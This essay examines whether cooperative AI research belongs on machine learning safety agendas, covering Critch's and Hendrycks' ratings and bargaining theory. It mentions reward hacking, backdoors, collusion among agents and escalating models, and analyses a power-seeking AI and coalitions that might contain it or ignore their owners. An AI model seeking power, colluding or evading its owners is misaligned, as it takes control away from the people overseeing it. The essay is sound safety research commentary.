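# Cooperative AI as systemic safety research: why machine learning safety agendas list it, and whether it lowers catastrophic risk

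## What cooperation and systemic safety mean in machine learning

Cooperative AI is research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. It covers software that helps people settle disputes and software agents that have to cooperate with one another. Some researchers count it as safety work and place it under systemic safety, which is research that reduces hazards in the setting where people build and use AI, rather than inside a model. They hope it will lower catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of sudden harm on the scale of mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity never recovers. Whether cooperative AI can lower catastrophic risk is an open question, and much of the evidence comes from games and simulations.

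### The four areas of machine learning safety

Machine learning engineers use an algorithm to adjust a program's numerical settings until the program does well on examples or earns a high score, rather than writing its rules by hand. The resulting systems are hard to inspect and can fail in ways their builders did not foresee. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sorts research on preventing such failures into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety.

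Robustness means that a system keeps working when it faces an attacker or a rare event. A self-driving car has to recognise a stop sign that is tilted or half hidden, and ignore one on a pedestrian's shirt. Monitoring means detecting trouble, for example with alarms that warn an operator when a system meets something abnormal, or scans for a hidden "backdoor" that makes a model misbehave on an attacker's cue. Alignment concerns the goals a system pursues. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a program that learned to score highly in a boat-racing game without finishing the race. It went the wrong way, caught fire and rammed other boats, because the score was only a stand-in for what the designers wanted.

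Unlike research in the other three areas, systemic safety research leaves the model as it is and uses machine learning to improve its surroundings. The reasoning is that AI systems are more likely to fail, or to end up in the wrong hands, where those surroundings are insecure or turbulent. Hendrycks and colleagues discussed two problems at length, defending computers against cyberattack and helping institutions make better-informed decisions. They gave cooperation one sentence, which said it might grow into a research area of its own.

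A simple formula shows how the four areas divide the work. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, took it over from general risk analysis:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

A hazard is a source of danger, measured in the formula by how severe and how common it is. Exposure is how much people or things come into contact with the hazard, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them when they do. For example, a driver can reduce the hazard by slowing down, exposure by choosing a safer road, and vulnerability by wearing a seatbelt.

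Under this scheme, robustness lowers vulnerability, monitoring lowers exposure, and alignment lowers the hazard that comes from the model itself. Systemic safety can reduce all three. In the car example, a road authority can do this by cutting the speed limit, rebuilding a bad junction and making seatbelts compulsory, without changing the design of any car. Cooperation research would work in a similar way if it succeeded. Fewer conflicts would mean less hazard, and agents that could jointly contain a dangerous agent would be less vulnerable to it.

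The formula is notional. Hendrycks and Mazeika say that the multiplication signs only indicate interaction, so nobody can use it to calculate how much a given piece of cooperation research is worth. They also argue that researchers should not have to connect their work directly to a particular accident, since accidents in complex systems usually have many contributing causes, including feedback loops, commercial pressure and poor safety culture. This is a fair point about accidents, but it makes claims about systemic safety harder to check than claims about, say, a better detector of stop signs, because diffuse benefits are difficult to measure.

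### Cooperative AI and its four capabilities

The definition at the start of this section comes from *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which proposed the field under that name. Dafoe and colleagues wanted a narrow meaning, so that "cooperative" would not become another word for "good". They take everyone's preferences as given and ask how the parties can do better together.

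This separates cooperative AI from alignment. An agent is an AI system that chooses actions over several steps in pursuit of a goal, and its principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Alignment is about the relation between agent and principal, which Dafoe and colleagues call a "vertical" problem, in which the principal's wishes take priority and the agent should follow them. Cooperative AI is mainly about the "horizontal" relations among several principals, none of whom has priority over the rest. Success at one does not bring success at the other. For example, two perfectly obedient agents can still lead their principals into a ruinous dispute, as two loyal lawyers can.

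Dafoe and colleagues group the skills that cooperation requires under four headings, and they illustrate each with self-driving cars.

- Understanding is the ability to predict what others will do and to take account of what they believe and want, as when a car judges whether a pedestrian who is hurrying along with his eyes on his phone has noticed it.
- Communication is the sharing of information that others can interpret and trust, as when a car warns the vehicles behind it of debris on the road.
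- Commitment is the ability to make a promise or threat believable: a driver may open a gap for a car that wants to cross several lanes, but only if that car can bind itself to keep moving and not settle in front of him.
- Institutions are the rules and customs that shape everybody's behaviour at once, from the convention about which side of the road to drive on to a congestion charge.

All four are capabilities, which an agent can have without the disposition to use them for cooperation. A driver who is good at predicting what other motorists will do can use that skill to let them in or to cut them off. Hendrycks and Mazeika also ask for dispositions, such as helping strangers and returning help. A test may show that an agent can cooperate without showing whether it will.

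AI can be a tool or a party in a cooperation problem. A translation program used by two negotiators is a tool, because the people have the stakes and make the decisions. An assistant that answers its owner's email and arranges deals without asking is closer to a party, because its own choices help determine the outcome. Dafoe and colleagues expect machines to take over some of the work of cooperating from people, as when self-driving cars coordinate directly with each other. The two roles need separate evidence, since an experiment in which software helps a divided group of citizens agree has little bearing on whether two purchasing agents, left alone, would avoid a destructive price war.

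### Common interest, mixed motives and the prisoner's dilemma

The difficulty of cooperating depends mainly on how much the parties want the same thing. In a common-interest setting, all parties rank the possible outcomes identically. For example, two friends who want to meet only need to compare calendars, and if they fail, the cause is confusion rather than rivalry. In a mixed-motive setting, such as trade, arms control or merging traffic, the parties' interests overlap but differ, so they can gain together but can also end up in conflict. In pure conflict, such as chess, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so the parties have no reason to cooperate.

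Two players with two options each can face 144 distinct games, counting only differences in how the players rank the outcomes. Dafoe and colleagues point out that the overwhelming majority of these games contain some common interest, so few are pure conflict. Yet many of machine learning's best-known successes had come in chess, go and two-player poker, which are pure conflict. Dafoe and colleagues also counted citations to research on situations with several agents. Work on pure conflict received 10 to 15 per cent of these citations in machine learning papers, compared with 2 per cent in economics. They used keywords as a rough proxy for the type of situation, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap is large.

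The standard example of a mixed-motive setting is the prisoner's dilemma. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* recounts, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form in 1950 at the Rand Corporation, which was interested in game theory partly for its possible use in nuclear strategy. The name refers to a story about two suspects in separate cells, each of whom can keep silent or inform on the other. Any pair of players will do. Each chooses to cooperate or to defect, without knowing the other's choice, and they receive the following points (A's come first):

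| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 points by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting, whatever B does. B is in the same position and reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

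Mutual defection is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A player who switched to cooperation would drop from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, since either player could switch to defection and get 5. Yet mutual defection is not on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes where no player can do better unless another does worse. Mutual cooperation is on the frontier. So are the two outcomes where one player defects and the other cooperates, because the exploited player can gain only at the exploiter's expense. The frontier therefore excludes wasteful outcomes but not unfair ones. A situation like this, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do so, is called a social dilemma, and it can involve any number of agents.

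As Dafoe and colleagues note, a conditional commitment would get the two players to cooperate. Suppose A could bind itself to cooperate if and only if B does. B would then be choosing between 3 points for cooperating and 1 for defecting, and would cooperate. More information would not help, since the players already know everything relevant. Conversation by itself would not help either, since a player could break a promise to cooperate without penalty.

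### Why repetition changes the answer

Repeated play can substitute for a binding promise, because each player can make its future conduct depend on what the other does now. The political scientist Robert Axelrod calls this the "shadow of the future". Axelrod (2000) argues that even egoists have a reason to reciprocate when they do not know which round will be the last.

Whether players keep cooperating depends on how much they value future rounds. Let δ (delta) be the weight a player gives to a point in the next round relative to a point now, so that a point two rounds away has weight δ², and so on. This weight can reflect impatience or the chance that there will be another round. Suppose both players follow a strategy called "grim trigger", in which each cooperates until the other defects, then defects forever.

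A player who keeps cooperating receives 3 points in every round, which is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, or 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects now receives 5 points once and 1 point in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The course notes *Repeated Strategic Game* contain the same derivation with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 in place of 5, 3 and 1, and also arrive at one half. Defecting gains 2 points today and loses 2 points in each later round. At δ = 0.5, all the later rounds together count exactly as much as today (a half, plus a quarter, plus an eighth, and so on), so the gain and the loss cancel. At δ = 0.4, defection is worth about 5.7 points and cooperation 5. At δ = 0.6, defection is worth 6.5 and cooperation 7.5.

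The figure of 0.5 applies to grim trigger, the harshest punishment available in this game. Tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move, is milder and requires more patient players. A player facing it can defect once, accept one round of punishment and then return to cooperation, earning 5 and then 0 instead of 3 in both rounds. With these payoffs, this stops being attractive only when δ reaches two thirds. But tit for tat allows two players to restore cooperation after a defection, whereas under grim trigger a single defection, even an accidental one, ends cooperation for good.

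None of this shows that players will cooperate. Above the threshold, cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is permanent defection, and a player gains nothing by being the only one to stop defecting. The result also depends on the players not knowing which round is last. If both know and can reason backwards from it, they will defect in that round, therefore in the one before, and so on back to the first. Reciprocity is weakest in the situations that people worried about catastrophe have in mind, where one defection, such as a surprise attack, could destroy the other side and leave no later round in which to punish it.

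The calculation also assumes that players know the payoffs and maximise their own total, which is only roughly true of the AI agents that researchers place in such games. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error in a particular environment, where a numerical reward makes some actions more likely in future, so its behaviour depends heavily on that reward and on the partners it trained with. Other agents are built on language models, which first learn to predict text and usually receive further training, often by reinforcement learning too. Such an agent takes in a written description of its situation and produces its next move as text, so it can play a game it was never trained on, but its choices may shift with the wording of the description.

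## How cooperation came to be listed as a safety goal

In 2020 two groups of researchers proposed cooperation as a goal for AI, one hoping to solve human problems and the other to prevent human extinction. Machine learning safety agendas first mentioned cooperation in 2021, in a single sentence, and by 2022 it had a full entry and the top rating for importance. These agendas are good evidence of what their authors believed and when, but the importance ratings are judgements rather than measurements.

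### Two agendas from 2020

By 2020 many researchers were trying to give AI qualities such as safety, fairness, robustness and interpretability (making a system's decisions understandable to people). Dafoe and colleagues recommended adding cooperation as a separate goal alongside safety, rather than as a part of it. They preferred the name "Cooperative AI" to "multi-agent AI" or "game theory" because it describes the purpose of the research.

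Dafoe and colleagues based their case mainly on the number of problems that better cooperation could ease. They mentioned nuclear war, climate change and trade, and discussed pandemics at more length. Countries would gain from pooling medical supplies and sharing news of outbreaks, but in a crisis each comes under pressure to break its promises and keep supplies at home. The researchers did not expect the new field to tackle such problems at first, but they wanted it to start early because cooperation depends on shared conventions, and bad ones are hard to replace once many systems rely on them. Most of their argument is about how AI could help with dangers people already face, and does not depend on AI itself being a threat to humanity.

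Andrew Critch and David Krueger started from that threat in their May 2020 report, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. CHAI, the research centre where Critch worked, described it as an attempt to explain how 29 directions of AI research bear on existential risk. The report introduced the term "prepotent" for an AI system that would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and that humanity could not stop. Such a system could threaten human existence without being superintelligent, so it might arrive sooner than superintelligence. Dafoe and colleagues cited the report in a footnote as a safety agenda partly about cooperation, so the link between cooperation and existential risk is older than the machine learning safety agendas of 2021 and 2022.

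### Critch's scores for research areas

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (November 2020), Critch scored ten established research areas by how much they would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something equally bad. He also scored how neglected each area was, meaning how far its technical progress fell short of what was needed, regardless of how much excitement there was about it.

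Cooperative AI had no row of its own. The two closest areas were multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents in a shared environment, and computational social choice, which designs algorithms for turning individuals' preferences into group decisions. Critch scored them very differently, as this selection from his table shows (all scores are out of ten, and those for 2030 are his forecasts):

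| Research area | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability in machine learning | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning a low score because he expected companies to use it mainly to deploy fleets of fast-moving machines, which might endanger society. He thought more highly of the part of the field that looks for ways to make separately trained agents cooperate in competitive settings, because this could prevent conflicts in which people would be bystanders. But he worried that even this work might lead machines to cooperate in ways that left people out.

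Critch rated computational social choice higher because of how he thought technical research could affect policy. In his view, governments rarely demand what looks impossible, so a researcher who shows that a safeguard works makes it harder for companies to refuse it. He expected AI systems to act too quickly for people to monitor, so other algorithms would have to hold them to account, and someone would have to work out what society wanted those algorithms to enforce. He also thought interpretability would help institutions that rely heavily on AI to understand one another's systems and so cooperate. Critch valued cooperation but expected more of it to come from rules and transparency than from better-trained groups of agents.

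Critch called the scores entirely subjective and said he had hardly deferred to other researchers in making them. Paul Christiano, who works on alignment, challenged several of them in comments on the post. He was struck by the gap between the scores for computational social choice and multi-agent reinforcement learning, and said he would have ordered the areas differently. He disagreed more strongly with Critch's view that alignment research does little for existential safety. He argued that if developers learn to make each AI system do what its user wants, companies and governments could use such systems too, and systems acting for different people could deal with each other through markets and democracies. He asked which of the remaining risks called for technical research.

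Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful assistant does not make society more stable, and might only speed it towards disaster. If AI did destroy humanity, he thought the cause would most likely be something other than individual systems having the wrong goals.

Whether cooperation needs its own place on a safety agenda depends largely on who is right. Cooperation research is a useful extra if existing institutions can absorb well-aligned AI, but if they cannot, much of the danger would remain even after alignment was completely solved. A third commenter, Sammy Martin, gave a reason to do the research before settling the argument. Experiments with agents in social dilemmas might uncover a harmful way of coordinating that a regulation could prevent, and nobody can know in advance whether they will.

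### From one sentence to a full entry

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues gave software that could help regulators audit AI companies as an example of work that might one day belong to systemic safety. Their second example was "using ML to help facilitate cooperation" (ML is machine learning). Both examples treat machine learning as a tool, and the sentence about cooperation doesn't specify who would be cooperating.

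In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika described a different problem. They wanted AI models that are themselves skilled at cooperating, and methods for escaping bad equilibria "either between humans and AIs or multiple AIs with each other". This description does not include cooperation between people, although their later remark that cooperation would make the world less politically turbulent depends on it. The same year, Hendrycks and a co-author published a longer version of the entry in a forum post, *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). It also covers AI systems dealing with people and with each other, but leaves out routine human–robot interaction, such as a robot communicating with a person during a standard task.

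The new description fits less well under systemic safety, which concerns AI's surroundings. A program that helps two governments negotiate improves those surroundings, but training an agent to help strangers changes the agent itself, which is usually alignment work. One can still defend the classification on the grounds that every agent is part of the other agents' surroundings.

Cooperation may have grown from a sentence to an entry partly because the later texts had a different audience, and not necessarily because anyone had changed their mind. Hendrycks and his co-author explain that the 2021 paper was for academics, many of whom would not have welcomed a full discussion of existential risk. The 2022 texts were for readers who wanted one.

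### The 2022 ratings

Hendrycks and Mazeika rated 12 research problems from one to three on importance, neglectedness and tractability. By importance they meant how much risk substantial progress would remove, by neglectedness how underexplored the problem was, and by tractability how much progress extra resources would probably bring. The three systemic safety problems received these ratings:

| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
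|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Machine learning for better decisions by leaders | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The forum post has the same ratings for cooperative AI, with a line of explanation for each. Hendrycks and his co-author gave it three for importance because they considered it the area of systemic safety "most targeted towards the reduction of AI x-risk". This is a modest claim, since it ranks cooperative AI first among only three areas. Nine of the 12 problems in the table also received a three for importance, cooperative AI included, so the rating does little to distinguish it.

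Hendrycks and Mazeika offer some support for the claim elsewhere, where they match research problems to eight speculative hazards. They list cooperative AI as a partial remedy for four of them: weaponised AI, the locking in of bad values or institutions, deceptive AI and power-seeking AI. They list better decision-making for two and cyberdefence for one. Because they argue for each link in only a sentence or so, the count shows how widely they thought cooperation would help but is little evidence of how much risk it would remove.

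Cooperative AI scored lowest on tractability, receiving a one, as did only two other problems. The reason given in the forum post is that researchers found it especially difficult to do meaningful work on several agents making long sequences of decisions. This reason is now somewhat dated because language-model agents have made experiments much easier to set up, though easier experiments don't necessarily lead to progress. Hendrycks and Mazeika had also warned that all their ratings were rough estimates that would probably change.

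Hendrycks and his co-author also wanted safety researchers to avoid capabilities externalities, which are side effects by which safety research speeds up general AI capability. For instance, agents that train on cooperative games may only become better at games. Hendrycks and his co-author thought researchers could avoid this more easily by giving agents a disposition to cooperate. This advice is in tension with the programme of Dafoe and colleagues, who had organised the field around capabilities such as predicting what others will do, because better prediction helps an agent with many things besides cooperation.

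The forum entry ends with two criticisms, which Hendrycks and his co-author include without necessarily accepting. One is that cooperation is too closely linked to collusion to be worth pursuing. They partly answer this by recommending traits of little use to a closed group, such as a willingness to help strangers.

The other criticism is that cooperation ties agents more closely together, so that failures spread faster and the worst ones become more extreme. Similarly, neighbouring electricity grids that share power can cover each other's shortages, but a fault in one can black out several. The entry does not answer this criticism directly. The criticism is serious because part of the case for cooperative AI is that a group of cooperating systems could restrain a dangerous one. If close connections weaken the group and favour its most extreme agents, as the criticism claims, cooperation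 could undermine that protection.

### Whether cooperation was a neglected problem

Hendrycks and his co-author justified the neglectedness score of three by saying that few researchers were working in the area. A reader objected in a comment under the post that multi-agent reinforcement learning was a large and growing field. The reader cited a paper which noted that Google Scholar indexed nearly 10,000 papers on the subject in 2020 alone, and a review that divided recent research into four groups, including learning to communicate and learning to cooperate. Hendrycks and his co-author had said at the start of the post that every entry would cover current research, but the entry on cooperative AI does not, so readers have no account of the field from them to compare with the reader's figure.

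The figure overstates the amount of relevant work, because a search count includes papers that only mention a topic, and many papers on multi-agent learning are about winning. The citation analysis by Dafoe and colleagues also found machine learning unusually focused on pure conflict. But a field with that focus can still produce a great deal of research on cooperation, and in 2020 Dafoe and colleagues saw multi-agent learning turning towards games of common interest, with mixed-motive games also gaining ground.

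Critch's scores also support the reader's view. He gave multi-agent reinforcement learning four out of ten for neglect in 2020 and expected the score to fall to zero by 2030. He was scoring technical progress rather than popularity, so the scores don't simply reflect the number of papers published. But he doubted that the field would become more concerned with the public good as it grew.

One could defend the rating by applying it only to research on agents that cooperate reliably in unfamiliar settings and could help contain a dangerous AI. Few people were probably working on that in 2022. But almost any field looks neglected if it is defined narrowly enough, and a researcher entering this one could have borrowed methods and test environments from the larger neighboring field. The objection refutes the claim that few researchers were studying cooperation among AI agents, but not the weaker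 claim that few of them were doing so with catastrophic risk in mind. A rating of two would have fit the evidence better than a three.

### The turn to multi-agent risk

By 2025 the field had its own organisation, the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025). The report names miscoordination, conflict and collusion as the three main kinds of failure among AI agents. Collusion had been an objection to cooperation research in 2022, but the report lists it among the problems the research is meant to prevent. The aim is no longer just to increase cooperation, because agents can also cooperate when people need them not to.

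Hammond and colleagues also look beyond agents' willingness and ability to cooperate. They think that the structure of the networks connecting agents and the security of multi-agent systems are among the factors that can lead to failure, and they treat the results as a matter for governance and ethics as well as safety. This subject is wider than the one-line suggestion of 2021, and its connection with risk no longer depends on the label of systemic safety. Their work is weaker evidence that safety researchers in general had come to regard cooperation as a priority, since a foundation devoted to cooperative AI has already decided that the subject matters.

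## Arguments that conflict could lead to catastrophe

The 2022 agenda gave cooperation its highest rating for importance but argued for it in only a few sentences. The full case contains three arguments: that AI could help prevent wars between people, that AI agents might fight each other on behalf of the people they serve, and that cooperating AI systems could contain one that tried to seize power. These arguments rest on different premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

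### War and rivalry between people

The argument from human conflict is that when great powers fear each other, they race for new weapons and put AI systems into use before they are safe, which makes a catastrophe more likely. AI tools that helped governments settle disputes would reduce this fear and therefore the risk.

No single entry in the agenda contains this whole chain. The link to weapons comes from the entry on cyberdefence, where Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that large automated cyberattacks could start a conflict between great powers, and that such conflicts push countries to develop devastating weapons, including weaponised AI. The link to hasty deployment comes from the entry on better decisions by leaders in the forum post, where Hendrycks and his co-author suggest that good forecasts could discourage people from rushing out a system in the mistaken belief that a rival is ahead.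 The entry on cooperation says only that cooperation makes conflict less likely and the world "less politically turbulent". On weaponised AI in particular, Hendrycks and Mazeika say that cyberdefence and better decisions make it less likely, and that cooperative AI could "partially help rein in" such weapons once they exist.

Hendrycks and his co-author also note an objection to the link between war and extinction: if nuclear weapons are not much of an existential risk, a third world war is unlikely to be a large one either. The objection is weaker for catastrophic risk, since a war that killed hundreds of millions of people would be a catastrophe even if humanity recovered.

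The weakest premise is that better tools would reduce the tension. Governments already have diplomats, interpreters and mediators, and when talks fail, the cause is often that one side distrusts the other or hopes to gain by holding out. Hammond and colleagues agree that AI could search a wider range of compromises and monitor whether the parties keep to an agreement, but they warn that rivalry also gives each side a reason to use AI to get ahead. Experiments in which AI helps members of the public to agree are weak evidence that it would help rival governments do so. In simulated crises, language models playing governments have sometimes escalated when peaceful options were available.

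### AI agents on opposite sides

The argument from conflict between AI systems applies even if alignment succeeds and every agent does what its principal wants. It has four steps:

1. Many powerful agents will act for principals whose interests differ.
2. Each agent, being aligned, will take its principal's side.
3. Some of their disputes will end in a fight, although a settlement would have left both principals better off.
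4. Some of the agents will control weapons or vital infrastructure, so a fight could kill people on a large scale.

Hendrycks and his co-author think a world with many differently aligned agents is highly plausible, partly because groups often decide better than individuals and partly because agents have reason not to give one agent all the control. They add that even if each superintelligence were fully aligned with one person, the superintelligences and their owners could still end up in "game-theoretic tragedies". Hammond and colleagues go further, saying that capable, aligned agents could produce disastrous outcomes even when their goals are very similar. They accept that agents can help less when their principals are bitterly opposed, but think pure conflict is fairly rare in practice.

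The fourth step depends on how much authority people hand over to AI agents. Hammond and colleagues recount that during the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known as "Dead Hand", to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders could no longer give the order. A government may therefore automate even this decision when it fears losing the ability to retaliate. But most agents will have far less power, and their conflicts will waste money rather than kill people.

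The third step is the weakest because it seems to require capable agents to foolishly fight when both sides would be better off settling. Economists and political scientists have studied the same puzzle in lawsuits, strikes and wars, and argue that sensible choices on both sides can lead to a fight.

### Containing a power-seeking system

The restraint argument applies if alignment has failed in at least one powerful AI system and that system tries to gain more power than people want it to have. If other AI systems can cooperate, they can combine against it, so research on cooperation gives people a defence that does not depend on every system being safe.

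Hendrycks and his co-author say this can work only if the group has more power than the system it is trying to contain. They think this is realistic because being the most intelligent does not guarantee control, just as the person with the highest IQ does not rule the world. They also suggest tracking and regulating the supply of GPUs, the chips that run most AI, so that no system outgrows the rest. But they concede that a small advantage can sometimes grow into a large one, and that a few extreme cases increasingly dominate outcomes.

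Systems that together have more power than a power-seeking system may still fail to contain it. Suppose the power-seeking system controls 30 per cent of the world's computing power and seven others control 10 per cent each. Any four of the seven could outweigh it, but opposing it is dangerous, so each would prefer to leave the job to the others. If four stand aside, the remaining three only match it. Containment is therefore itself a social dilemma, and cooperation research might help the seven act together. Computing power is also a crude measure of strength, since a smaller system might win by striking first.

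The most doubtful premise is that the other systems would use their power for people's benefit. Hendrycks and Mazeika hope that cooperative systems will "collectively domesticate" selfish or misaligned ones, which assumes that most systems are neither. Yet Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a small number of similar models, with the same flaws. If a fault in training made one system seek power, several of the seven might share it. A coalition strong enough to contain the most powerful AI in the world might also be strong enough to ignore its owners. The restraint argument allows for a few misaligned systems, but it depends on alignment working for most of them.

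### Why capable agents might fight

The standard account of why rational parties end up in costly conflict comes from the political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995). Fearon argued that under very broad conditions some peaceful bargain would satisfy both states, so an explanation of war has to show what stops leaders from reaching it. Many scholars had assumed that rational states sometimes fight because no such bargain exists.

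A simple example shows why there is nearly always a bargain that both sides prefer to fighting. Two parties, A and B, dispute a prize worth 100. Fighting costs each of them 10, and each has an even chance of winning the whole prize. Each can therefore expect 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40 from fighting. Both do better with any split that gives each of them more than 40, which means A gets between 40 and 60 and B gets the rest.

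The same reasoning works for other figures. Let p be A's chance of winning, V the value of the prize, and a and b the costs of fighting to A and B. A will accept any share above pV − a, and B will let A have any share below pV + b. The gap between these limits is a + b, the total cost of the fight. If A's chance of winning were 0.8, the range would move to between 70 and 90 but would be just as wide. As long as fighting costs something, the parties agree about the odds, and they can divide the prize, some deal is better for both than fighting.

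Now suppose they disagree about the odds. A thinks its chance of winning is 0.7, and B thinks its own chance is 0.6. A expects 60 from fighting and B expects 50, so together they demand at least 110 from a prize of 100. No split can satisfy both, so they fight. At least one of them is too optimistic, and the fight destroys 20 that they could have shared.

Overconfidence about winning explains small fights better than ruinous ones. If fighting cost each party 20 instead of 10, they would demand only 50 and 40, and could settle despite their optimism. If it cost each of them 50, they could still barely settle even if both were certain of victory. Overconfidence is therefore unlikely to cause a mutually ruinous war by itself, provided that the parties judge the costs correctly and the decision-makers care about them.

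It is also unclear why rational parties would keep disagreeing about the odds. Fearon cites a result by the mathematician Robert Aumann, which implies that two rational parties cannot hold different estimates if their rationality and estimates are common knowledge. Each would treat the other's confidence as evidence and adjust its own view. A lasting disagreement suggests that they have different information, and Fearon points out that each has a reason to misrepresent what it knows. For example, he quotes the historian Ian Nish, who wrote that many Russians had a scornful view of Japan's military before the war of 1904–5. Nish suggested that the Japanese army's policy of secrecy might have been the reason. The British, Japan's recent allies, had a better idea of its strength.

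Private information can cause a fight even when neither party makes a mistake. Suppose A and B dispute something worth 100 and agree that each would have an even chance of winning a fight. Whoever wins, A would suffer losses of 10 and B would suffer losses of either 10 or 30, but only B knows which. A makes one final offer. B will accept 40 if its losses would be 10, and 20 if they would be 30. A can avoid a fight by offering 40 and keeping 60. If it offers 20, it keeps 80 if B's losses would be high, but otherwise it has to fight, which is worth only 40 to it on average. If A thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that B's losses would be high, offering 20 is worth 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 40 = 64 on average. This is more than 60, so A makes the low offer and accepts a 40 per cent chance of a fight.

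B cannot prevent this by announcing that fighting would do it little harm, because it would say the same thing if the harm would be great. It could do something that a bluffing party would not be willing to do, such as mobilising an army, but that may make a fight more likely. Repeated dealings can help, as Fearon notes, by letting a party build a reputation. That would be easy for agents that trade thousands of times a day, but impossible in a once-in-a-lifetime crisis.

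Fearon's other explanation is a commitment problem, in which both parties would prefer a deal to fighting but cannot trust each other to keep it. Suppose 20 of the prize is available this year and the other 80 next year, and A's chance of winning a fight will rise from 0.5 now to 0.9 next year. If B fights now for the whole prize, it can expect 40. If it waits, it will get at most 20 this year. Fighting for the remaining 80 next year would be worth 0.1 × 80 − 10 = −2 to B, so A would not have to offer it anything. B therefore attacks now, although a lasting even split would have given each side 50. A could promise to keep sharing, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger.

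Hammond and colleagues mention the hypothesis that Germany's fear of a rising Russia helped cause the First World War, which Russia might have prevented if it could have committed to not expanding. Rapid progress in AI could create similar fears in a country that was falling behind and expected the gap to keep growing. Unlike overconfidence, such fears could lead to conflict even if no one misjudged the odds.

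A third possible explanation is that the parties cannot divide the prize, as when two countries claim the same holy city. Powell (2006) argues that this is another commitment problem. The parties could avoid the damage of fighting by drawing lots for the city, but the loser might refuse to give it up.

Bargaining theory makes the third step of the argument about AI agents believable, but it does not show how often agents would fight. In *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), Gartzke argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The low offer in the example leads to peace more often than to war, and an observer who knew everything A knew could not tell which would follow.

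Leaders may also gain from a war while their people suffer the harm, a cause that Fearon considered very important in practice but set aside. An AI agent that cared about winning but not about its principal's losses would be in a similar position. Better alignment would remove this cause, but private information and commitment problems would remain.

### Remedies from game theory

Researchers have proposed several ways for AI agents to overcome these obstacles, some of which people cannot easily use.

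One is verifiable disclosure, which addresses private information. If B could prove that fighting would cost it only 10, A would offer 40 and they would settle. Hammond and colleagues describe "unravelling" arguments, in which proof by some parties puts pressure on the rest to disclose too. The party with the best news reveals it, and the others infer that anyone who stays silent has something worse to report. The party with the next best news then has a reason to reveal it, and so on. AI agents might prove things more easily than governments can, because others could inspect their code and cryptography can confirm some facts without exposing the data behind them.

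But proving something can reveal too much, as when an army demonstrates its strength by revealing its battle plan and so shows the enemy how to defeat it. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by DiGiovanni and Clifton, who showed that agents can reach new efficient equilibria if they can reveal information on condition that doing so will not leave them worse off. Someone still has to enforce that condition, and the other side has to know that the code it inspected is the code in use, since a principal could show one agent and deploy another.

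Conditional commitments address the problem of trust, as they did in the prisoner's dilemma, but in bargaining they can also be used to coerce. In the original example, A could bind itself to fight unless it received 59. B would then get 41 by giving in and could expect 40 from fighting, so it would give in. B has the same incentive to commit first, and if both commit at once, they demand 118 from a prize of 100 and have to fight. Hammond and colleagues call this contest a "commitment race". They also note that ransomware would work better if the hacker could guarantee that the victim's files would be restored after payment.

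Keeping a person in charge of the final decision would make a mistaken commitment less dangerous, but would also make every commitment less believable, since the person might back down. Human control can also fail. Hammond and colleagues describe how an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, killing both people on board. The operators had a minute to overrule the system but trusted it.

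Another proposal is to let programs read each other's code before they act, an idea that dates back at least to the 1980s. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. Two copies would cooperate and get 3 points each. A player who submitted anything else would face defection and get at most 1 point, so neither player has a reason to change programs. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even if the players meet only once, when ordinary reciprocity would fail.

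The exact-copy rule is fragile, however, because two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if one contains an extra blank line. Researchers have designed more tolerant programs that try to predict each other's actions, but the language models that companies now build into agents are far harder to read than a few lines of code. According to Hammond and colleagues, no one had put cooperation through code-reading to practical use by 2025. An agent could instead run a copy of its counterpart to see what it does, but few companies would want to give a copy to a rival.

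In a safe Pareto improvement, the principals give their agents instructions that differ from their true goals, in a way that leaves every principal at least as well off as before, however the bargaining would have gone. For example, two principals could agree that if talks break down, their agents will draw lots with the same odds as a fight. They would also tell the agents to bargain exactly as if a breakdown meant a real fight. The agents would then make the same demands and reach the same settlements as before, but a breakdown would give each principal an average of 50 instead of 40.

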